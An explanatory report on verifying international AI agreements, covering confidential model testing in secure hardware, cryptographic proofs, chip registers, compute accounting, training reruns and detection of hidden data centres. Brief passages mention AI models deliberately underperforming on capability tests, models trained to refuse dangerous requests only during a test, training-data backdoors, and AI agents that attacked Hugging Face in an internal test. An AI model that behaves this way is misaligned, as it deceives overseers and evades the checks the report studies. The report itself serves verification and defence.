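The lower score on the knowledge test is more worrying. The team had to compress the model to fit it into the protected area, storing its weights less precisely. The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two may behave differently, so a regulator should want the test run on the version that customers use.

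Newer AI chips have their own protected areas, so this compromise is often unnecessary. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all.

The number of chips in a protected system is also growing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the technique as limited to one AI chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a machine with several AI chips connected by encrypted links, where the verifier checks signed reports from both the main processor and the AI chips. This helps with testing large models, but a training run may use thousands of chips across many machines.

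### Trials with national institutes

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of the method by the British AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's proprietary model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

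People spent almost 27 minutes preparing and approving a tiny test, even though both sides wanted it to succeed. Rival governments would surely take much longer.

The 2026 trial involved real secrets. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a model from Google's Gemini Flash Lite series in a protected area. AVERI, a research institute that specialises in AI audits, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, could not see the questions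 or the answers.

Both sides may also want to keep some of their code secret, but each needs to know that the other's code won't leak its data. OpenMined's software lets them hide parts of a program if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the protected area.

Google could not fully meet this condition. Its model used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code. AVERI accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact operating system from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

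These gaps would matter far more to a hostile government than they did to AVERI. Trask and colleagues base the guarantee on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude. In this trial, Google was the cloud company, owned the model and helped to check the evidence, so a government that already suspected it of cheating would have had little reason to change its mind.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and data private, and intends to use the results in voluntary standards. The UK government has asked for advances in "verifiable confidential compute", including better resistance to leaks, in a call for information titled *Secure AI infrastructure*.

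### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not need to trust the chip maker. Firm B would publish a commitment to its model's weights. For each test question, it would then prove that the committed model gives exactly the reported answer. The verifier could check each proof without seeing the weights or knowing whose chips ran the model. But Firm B would have to see the questions to run the model and produce the proofs, whereas a protected area can hide them from the firm.

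These proofs take a lot of computation because they require cryptographic work for every elementary step of the model's arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. It cites zkLLM, a system that takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

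If each question needed one such proof, Firm B's test would take 250 hours, or a little over ten days. That might be acceptable for a model tested only once, before release. But the largest models now have more than a trillion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a single proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours, and the whole test would take more than two years. A hundred machines working in parallel could finish it in about eight days, assuming the method works on models so much larger than 13 billion parameters.

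Researchers are trying to divide up the work of producing a proof. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work at once. Hashes of the data passing between layers link the proofs. Each proof is about 7 kilobytes for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to prove how a firm trained a model, which is a much larger computation. Its running times are estimates, because the researchers timed individual operations on artificial data and added up the times.

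Anchuri and colleagues propose a cheaper method that is not zero-knowledge. The firm commits to all the intermediate numbers that its model produced on the way to an answer. The verifier picks a random number in the output, checks it against the numbers that fed into it, picks one of those, and continues back to the question. At each step it checks the equation

a_j = φ(sum of w_ij × a_i)

where a_j is the number under examination, the a_i are the numbers that fed into it, the w_ij are the model's weights, and φ is a simple fixed function.

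Suppose two numbers, 4 and 3, feed into a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and φ leaves positive results unchanged. The third number should be 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the firm committed to 2.0 for that number, the verifier can tell that it is wrong.

Checking isolated numbers at random works less well, because two different models often disagree only in their later layers. A path from the answer back to the question is harder to fake. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably caught substitutions of models that behaved very differently. It takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, it may miss small changes that matter to regulators, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests only during the test.

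| | Test in a protected area | Zero-knowledge proof | Random path checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier can conclude | The measured software produced this score | The committed model gave exactly this answer | A very different model probably did not give this answer |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker and the physical security of the machine | The cryptography and the checking software | Statistical differences between models |
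| What the method reveals | The score and the hashes | The questions, to the firm | The questions, to the firm; some of the model's internals, to the verifier |
| Models tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Up to about 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Added time | Under 7% on recent AI chips | Typically 1,000 times or more | Milliseconds for an answer |

The protected area is the only one of these methods that is close to practical use in 2026 for secret tests of the largest models. It also depends more than the others on who made the chip and who controls the building.

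### Who made the chip, and who has the keys to the building?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the processors and AI chips in these trials, are all American. A Chinese inspector who checks a signature from one of their chips is therefore relying on an American company's certificate. The US government might order that company to certify a false key, and signatures made with that key would still pass the inspector's check. An American inspector in China would face this problem even more directly if Firm B used Chinese chips, because the manufacturer would answer to the Chinese government.

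Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each government can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose the test uses chips from three makers, and there is an independent 5% chance that a hostile state has secretly compromised each maker's chips. The chance that it could forge all three attestations is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one set of chips would leak the model is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, so Firm B might reasonably refuse.

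Both sides could also inspect the hardware and the code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks several countries would need to audit both to build confidence that neither contains a backdoor. They could compile the code themselves, but inspecting a chip is much harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design is an unsolved problem. Inspectors could choose chips at random for destructive examination, but they would still need to recognise a malicious change among billions of transistors.

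A chip that works as designed may still not be secure against a dishonest owner. Designers built trusted execution environments to stop hostile software, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that they are not secure by design against someone with physical access. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could defeat the protection in several widely used products. Schnabl and colleagues had counted encrypted memory as a defence against physical attackers, which now looks too optimistic.

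Besides seeing the test questions, the host state could attest to tests that never took place if it extracted a chip's signing key. Harack considers the current technology probably good enough for commercial models, but he thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. This distinction seems right, because a national regulator can use protected areas to check firms it can visit and punish, while a foreign verifier has to assume that the state might help the firm cheat.

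### A genuine score from a poor test

A signature can't improve a bad test. If the 1,000 requests are too easy to refuse, Firm B's model will score well and the hardware will correctly attest to that score. Some models can also deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, which would make them look less dangerous than they are.

Chance affects the score too. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed Llama model on three computer set-ups, and it gave toxic answers 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the time. They attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. For a true rate of 2% and 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.6 percentage points. If a treaty set the limit at 2%, the same model could pass or fail by chance. The treaty would have to specify how many prompts the test needs and how to treat a borderline score.

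Firm B might also test a safe model and sell an unsafe one. The design in *Attestable Audits* addresses this well. When the firm puts its model into service, it loads the model into another protected area, which calculates the model's hash and compares it with the one in the public log. The service starts only if the hashes match, and each answer to a customer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model.

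Changing even one weight changes the hash, so every update would need a new test. Developers who update their models often would probably press for exceptions, and each exception would give a firm a chance to change more than it admitted.

Someone outside the firm also has to perform the check. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, where no customer was asking for signatures. Armies and intelligence agencies have no outside customers either.

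### Meters outside the chip

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding separate devices to existing data centres. A power meter would record how much electricity the chips use, and a bandwidth monitor would record how much data passes between them. Both would sign their readings, like the seismometers at test-ban stations, and report any attempt to tamper with them. Because the devices could come from different manufacturers than the chips, a state that had corrupted the chips would not automatically control the devices.

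Suppose each of Firm B's 30,000 chips uses 1 kilowatt when busy. If the firm declares that 10,000 of them stood idle for a week, but the meter shows close to 30 megawatts throughout, the declaration is almost certainly false. The meter can't show whether the extra chips were training a secret model or forecasting the weather. The bandwidth monitor might help, because chips that train one model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate customers' requests, but it can't measure what a computation is about either.

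A network tap copies the data that chips exchange so that a computer can compare it with the work the firm declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as a promising way to adapt existing data centres, although the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips. The copied data could contain the model itself, so the analysis would have to run on a computer that both sides had secured.

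A host would worry about any foreign device on its network, because the signed readings could carry the kind of hidden message Simmons discovered. But jointly designing and inspecting a meter should be easier than inspecting an AI chip, because a meter performs only one simple function.

### A neutral data centre

If the verifier can't trust a machine in Firm B's building, the test could take place in a neutral data centre. Both sides would build and guard the facility and inspect its equipment. Firm B would bring its encrypted model, the evaluator would bring its encrypted questions, and only the agreed result would leave. This resembles a room-sized version of the information barriers that engineers built for nuclear warheads.

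Harack and colleagues would pair such a centre with simple devices in ordinary data centres that produce the commitments, so Firm B couldn't bring a different model to the centre unnoticed. The secrecy would also protect the verifier because, as Harack points out, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

The centre could be small if it only ran tests. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a practical system would need more. Guarding a few racks around the clock is much easier than guarding Firm B's 30,000 chips.

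The centre's location would be harder to settle. The host state could seize the machines by force, and a building that held several countries' best models would be a tempting target for spies. Putting the centre in a third country that both sides trusted might reduce the risk of seizure. Firm B would still have to let its most valuable property leave its premises, and its government might forbid that.

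### How long would it take, and at what cost?

Experts disagree about how hard it would be to build hardware that could verify claims between states. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to the view that the task is impossible.

Tens of millions of dollars would be a small sum for this industry. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Firm A's 60,000 chips alone would have cost $1.8 billion. But the optimistic estimate of tens of millions may leave out the larger expense of replacing insecure AI chips already in use, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns states may need to do. According to the UN brief, developing sophisticated on-chip mechanisms and installing them in enough of the world's computers would take a few years. The brief recommends starting with cryptographic records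 and firms' own reports.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is less optimistic, and says that states could probably get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

The Google trial makes it less likely that such proof is impossible between friendly parties using a single AI chip. It is weak evidence about hostile states, because nobody in the trial was trying to cheat. Two newer projects come closer to that problem, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and repeats some of the computations to check them. It is also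 working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a machine's memory.

The other project, run by the start-up Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 chips and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The team chooses the tests and publishes the results, including the failures. Because Lucid cannot limit the tests to attacks its equipment can survive, this is a better rehearsal for a foreign inspection than a demonstration among partners is.

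## Can declared computing power be checked against the chips that exist and the work they did?

The monitoring equipment in these two projects covers only racks that inspectors already know about. To check the invented state's whole declaration, a verifier would also need to know whether 100,000 is the right number of chips and whether the declared training and use account for everything those chips did in the quarter. Nuclear inspectors answer similar questions with an inventory and a balance. Both methods have counterparts in computing, but the inventory carries over much better than the balance.

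### A register of chips

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, type, owner and location, and records every sale, move and disposal. Firms would keep it up to date and the regulator would check it. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of entries with the chips themselves.

A register is more useful if the verifier can compare it with records from outside the host state. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An international body could start counting at the factory and follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation.

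The balance equation for nuclear material then works for chips too. Suppose Firm A had 52,000 chips at its last stocktake. The manufacturer's sales records and the exporting country's customs records show that another 18,000 went to Firm A and its subsidiaries, and Firm A proves that it scrapped 2,000:

52,000 + 18,000 − 2,000 = 68,000

Firm A declares 60,000, so it has to explain where the other 8,000 went. As with sealed fuel assemblies, it can't blame measurement error.

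The method has gaps. Firm A could buy chips through a shell company in a third country, and the customs records would show no connection. A state that makes its own AI chips, as China does, has no foreign seller whose records could be checked against its report. Someone could also move the serial number from a working chip to a broken one. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest identifiers that are hard to copy, cameras, and random inspections from manufacture to destruction. They expect chips already in use to be a challenge, although inspectors could perhaps establish where many of them are and who owns them.

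A register is one of several nuclear tools that might suit AI. Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how hard each would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
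| Physical inventory listing | A confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | No central body can demand it |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish more about their computing use, incidents and audits | Medium | It depends on firms' consent |
| Open Source Information System, a database of published material | A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and news | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |

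The hardware report would cover memory, network equipment and cooling systems as well as chips. These items could expose hidden chips, because 8,000 chips need switches and coolers, and a firm that falsifies its chip count may forget to falsify the other figures.

Krawec's ratings describe how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would prove. A public database might provide the first hint of Firm A's rented hall, but finding nothing in it would be weak evidence that no such hall exists. The database would also need staff, as the IAEA's does. That database collects new material automatically twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard the entries by hand.

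### A balance for computing

Suppose the register is accurate and the state really has 100,000 chips. Each can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, and a quarter of 90 days has 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so only part of this capacity goes into useful work. That part is called utilisation. At 40%, which matches the speed assumed earlier for Firm A, the total for the quarter is

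100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The firms declare 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP for training models and 0.9 × 10^26 for using them, mostly to answer customers' requests. The remainder is

3.1 × 10^26 − 2.0 × 10^26 − 0.9 × 10^26 = 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is less than 7% of the total, but it is close to outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It is also twice the amount at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk.

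However, nobody measured the 40%. If utilisation was really somewhere between 35% and 45%, the result could be very different.

| Utilisation | Work the chips did (10^26 FLOP) | Left over after the declared 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 0.6 |

At 35% utilisation, the firms have declared more work than their chips could have done. At 45%, the gap would cover about three training runs the size of GPT-4's. The estimate varies by 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP between these two figures, about four times the gap that the verifier is trying to explain. The gap disappears at 37.3%, so the verifier would need to know the true utilisation to within less than three percentage points to say that anything was missing.

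The balance also leaves out undeclared chips. Firm A's 8,000 hidden chips could perform another 0.25 × 10^26 FLOP in the quarter, more than the gap, without changing any figure in the table.

### Can the verifier measure utilisation?

Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They describe three ways to narrow that range.

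The simplest check is to compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the declared work should have taken. The invented state's chips ran for 216 million hours. The declared 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 201 million hours at 40% utilisation and about 179 million at 45%. The verifier has to assume high utilisation, because otherwise an unusually efficient firm could finish early and use the spare hours in secret. But an honest firm with slower software would then appear to be hiding millions of hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such firms technical help, though a rival government might be reluctant to provide it.

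Another way is to measure electricity use and estimate how many operations it powered. The energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, and the temperature. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that training speed changed by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, so a firm could claim that repetition accounted for much of its electricity use. The agreement would have to limit how much repetition a firm could claim.

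The verifier could also compare the detailed pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. This might expose a secret training run even when the totals looked normal. But a firm might find a way to do the declared work in fewer hours, then use the remaining hours for secret training while imitating the expected pattern.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a less demanding test, in which data centre operators would keep a register of their jobs and show that enough of their chip-hours went on something other than a large training run. Some chips could be kept in small groups, with connections between the groups too slow for them to train a model together. If the invented state kept its 30,000 or so customer-serving chips in such groups, the verifier would need a balance only for the other 70,000. The uncertainty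 would fall by 30%, to about 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, still more than twice the gap.

### Rerunning a sample of the training

The balance takes the declared 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP of training on trust. A firm could inflate that figure to cover secret work, for example by declaring the same run twice or by submitting code full of calculations that it never performed. To test the figure, the verifier can repeat part of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed using this method to verify rules on AI in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, and it works roughly like this:

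1. During training, the firm regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's internal numbers at that moment. It also records which data it used next.
2. It puts a hash of each checkpoint in a log, so that it can't change the checkpoint later.
3. The verifier picks random segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the same data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

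The verifier can also use the sampling rule for nuclear stores to work out how many segments to repeat. If a run has 10,000 segments and 100 of them are false, repeating about 295 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

That is only 3% of the run, but 3% of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP would still occupy about 1,900 chips for a quarter. A neutral data centre could test a finished model with a few dozen chips. Shorter segments would reduce the work. If the firm divided the same run into 100,000 segments and 1,000 were false, the verifier would need about 299 reruns, each a tenth as long, and could do them with 190 chips. But the firm would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, 100,000 checkpoints would take up at least 200 million gigabytes.

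The firm doesn't have to keep every checkpoint. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme in which the firm puts a hash covering a batch of checkpoints in a public log, then learns which segments the verifier has drawn and deletes the checkpoints for the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often cheating works. They trained 2,700 small models, some honestly and some with various kinds of fraud. In one kind, the cheater stopped training early and resubmitted its last real checkpoint for every segment it had skipped. If a share s of the run is fake, the chance that it escapes a check of k segments should be at most (1 − s)^k. The table compares this limit with the results for ten segments.

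| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted chance of escaping | Fake runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | none |

The match is fairly good, and most of the excess in the top row seems to be due to chance in the draw. To catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was fake, a verifier would need to repeat 29 segments. The team also tried a check that needed less computation and used only statistics the trainer had reported. When a cheat copied those statistics from genuine training, the software was hardly better than chance at telling fake runs from genuine ones.

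Random sampling is unlikely to find a small change. If Firm A tampered with one segment in 10,000, 295 reruns would have a 3% chance of finding it. One segment may be enough to do harm, because a developer needs only a few pieces of training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off.

If the firm knows that the verifier will select exactly 295 segments, and learns of each selection during training, it can safely cheat after the last one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the firm never knows whether the checks have finished. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last segment ends with the finished model. Otherwise, the firm could present checkpoints from one run and a model from another.

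A more skilful cheat might fabricate checkpoints that pass the rerun. Researchers have shown that this can take less computation than honest training. Baker and colleagues list several defences. The starting numbers and the order of the data should be provably random, so that the firm can't choose them to reach a result prepared in advance. Models tend to memorise the data they were most recently trained on, so the verifier can test each checkpoint for this. Someone also has to inspect the code, because a "training" program could overwrite the model with numbers hidden in its data.

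It is unclear how well this would work against a determined state, because researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. SciCheck did not include cheats designed to defeat a rerun, and its largest models had about 500,000 parameters, whereas the largest commercial models have more than a trillion. A random data order is also impossible when a model learns from material it generates during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

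A verifier can test the declared use of models in a similar way, by rerunning a random sample of customers' requests. The firm would have to store those requests, which Baker and colleagues estimate would add around 0.01% to the cost of answering them. They suggest keeping the requests for perhaps only a few days, because customers may care more about their privacy.

### When honest reruns disagree

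Two computers can follow the same instructions correctly and get slightly different results. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

AI chips divide long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. When a model answers customers, the order can also depend on how busy the server is, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so the small rounding differences this causes can grow.

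The verifier can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough. Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between the rerun's result and the claimed result by the distance that the model moved during the segment:

error = |rerun result − claimed result| / |rerun result − starting point|

Suppose a model consists of a single number, which is 1.00 at the start of the segment and 1.20 at the end of the rerun. If the firm claimed 1.19, the error is 0.01 / 0.20, or 5%. If the firm skipped the segment and submitted the starting number again, the error is 100%.

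They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's honest reruns. For a program that tells cats from dogs, this gave limits between 5% and 84%. One cheat got through even though the verifier sampled a segment missing 15 of its 50 training steps, because the error was 58% and the limit was 65%. The rerun also wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of that program. At that rate, an international body checking one run from each of the three firms every quarter would accuse an honest firm about once every three years.

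*TAO* (2025) proposes a separate tolerance for each type of operation and a procedure that traces a dispute to a single operation. But any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, and *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious company could hide harmful changes among the rounding errors. It proposes reproducing a particular chip's rounding exactly on an ordinary processor. This worked every time in tests on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI. The verifier has to know which type of chip did the original work, which is another use for a register.

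Firms could also train in a way that removes the differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training fixes the order of every sum. They say anyone can repeat any step on a single NVIDIA or Apple chip, or an ordinary processor, and get the same bits. This slows training somewhat. They all work for Gensyn, which made the model, but it has published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so outsiders can test the claim. Firm A would never publish so much, so its reruns would have to be done in a neutral data centre.

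Exact repetition seems worth the drawbacks in an agreement between rivals, because a limit that can be 5% for one verifier and 84% for another would be hard to defend when a government disputes the result. The idea is not confined to small models, since Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic equipment.

### Six layers of evidence

Reruns test what the firms declared, but they can't show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to check: the declared work happened as described, it followed the rules, the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and there are no hidden chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four claims if states developed it fully.

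| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Attackers may defeat them, and states may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and reruns | Meters help estimate the total work, and reruns test the declared part | The estimates are imprecise |
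| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations safely | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

A government that wants to cheat will falsify whichever of the four claims is least well checked, so even excellent evidence about the declared training runs is of little use if nobody is looking for hidden data halls.

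The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, and they benefit from the large number of people who work on AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Builders, suppliers and accountants may also know about a secret data centre. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that firms send all the relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to a building that the verifier controls. Nobody watching from outside could then tell who had reported something.

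The layers may be less independent than they look, because a government that can frighten employees into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

### Finding a hall that nobody declared

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with spies and inspectors would find more.

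Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are in China's total and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the invented state declares.

A big data centre can be recognised in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A hall with 10,000 chips of NVIDIA's H100 type, each about as fast as the chips in the example, uses about 10 megawatts. The hall fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chillers normally found on a much larger building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The last column below shows how long each site would take to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at 40% utilisation.

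| Chips | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Over 9 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nearly 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that the figure rests on one study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for known data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Firm A's hidden hall of 8,000 chips would use about 8 megawatts, which falls between those sizes, so the study doesn't show whether satellites would find it. A hall of that size could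 pass the EU's threshold in 36 days.

These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put the chips underground and generate its own electricity. Even without such precautions, a steady load of 10 megawatts looks much like that of a cryptocurrency mine or a factory in the electricity company's records, and a foreign verifier would need the company's cooperation to see those records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

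A comparison of eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI found that most of the attention goes to monitoring known chips. One proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. A group near that size uses about as much electricity as a few homes with their heating on, so a satellite could not find it.

### Is nuclear material the wrong comparison?

Many people reject an "IAEA for AI" because nuclear technology and AI are so different. Krawec replies that critics usually compare whole organisations, when some of the IAEA's tools, such as its database of published material, have nothing to do with radioactivity. Her answer works for inventories and records but is less convincing for the balance, where the differences between the technologies affect the calculation.

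Hidden chips differ from diverted plutonium because they can be reused. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium still has 8 kg a year later, but 8,000 hidden chips keep adding computation, at about 10^26 FLOP a year. A declared chip can also do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next without leaving the building. Checking chips therefore requires both an inventory and continuous evidence of what they are doing, whereas checking a sealed container of plutonium requires only an intact seal.

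Baker and colleagues argue that chips are still the best thing to count. Training data and algorithms fit on a pocket-sized disk, and electricity and engineers have many other uses. Thousands of advanced AI chips working together take up a lot of space, and most of these chips do little except AI.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model with some dangerous ability halves every year. If training takes 10,000 chips running for a month today, it would take 1,250 chips running for a month in three years. The site's power draw would fall from 10 megawatts to 1.25, and satellites would probably miss it.

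Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and can prepare defences before the ability spreads. If preparing them took too long, states could restrict the manufacture of chips, at a high cost.

Sites may also shrink because chips get faster and developers learn to train one model across several small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that tracking chips from the factory works regardless of the size of the building where they end up. A secret factory would be easier to find than a secret data centre, and they consider it infeasible for now to build a secret factory that could make the most advanced chips. But factory tracking covers only new chips. Inspectors would still have to find the chips firms bought before the agreement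 began, and that stock grows with every untracked shipment.

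## Who should hold the evidence, and what should follow when figures do not match?

Suppose sales and disposal records imply that Firm A has 68,000 chips, but the invented state's regulator declares 60,000. Other governments can discover the difference only if somebody holds both figures and is allowed to compare them. They must then decide whether to respond to the 8,000-chip difference with a letter, an inspection or a trade ban. No international agreement on AI yet settles who should hold the figures or how governments should respond when they differ.

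### Who does the checking?

In what Harack and colleagues call direct verification, a state or an international body uses its own inspectors to examine another state's activities. Indirect verification relies on an intermediary, usually the national regulator. They expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and host states to prefer indirect verification because it helps them protect their most valuable secrets.

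In a mixed form, the international body could leave routine supervision to the regulator but keep the right to repeat a random sample of its work at the firms. Suppose the regulator visited 40 data centres in a quarter and filed false reports on four of them. If the body repeats ten visits, it has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. The regulator would have to file all its reports before learning which visits the body had chosen.

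The table shows one plausible way to divide the work under each form.

| | Other states inspect directly | An international body relies on the regulator | The body also tests a sample at the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The inspecting state keeps its own measurements | The regulator keeps the files and sends declarations | The regulator keeps the files and deposits encrypted copies abroad |
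| Keys | Each side holds the keys to its own records | The regulator holds them | Several parties hold shares of each key |
| Choice of inspections | The inspecting state chooses, within a quota | The regulator chooses which firms to visit; the body chooses which files to audit | The body draws visits at random and repeats them |
| What other members see | Whatever the inspecting state shares | The body's rating of the regulator | The result of each repeated test, without the firm's data |

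Direct inspection by states suits two rivals that can each afford a large inspectorate, as the United States and Russia could under New START. The drawback is that other countries learn only what one of the rivals chooses to reveal. Harack and colleagues think an international institution is particularly valuable when three or more states must follow complicated procedures together. They also mention peer certification, in which states send groups of experts to inspect one another.

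These forms can coexist. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses how well other countries supervise their airlines, and so does the UN's aviation agency. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state with an advanced AI industry might also run its own checks abroad, especially if it knew something about testing models that it didn't want to share with international staff.

Trager and colleagues' plan would let the international body monitor firms directly in states that ask for it. Other states might accept such monitoring if access to foreign chips and markets depended on it. Trager and colleagues warn that this condition would be controversial and could make the ordinary certificate less attractive.

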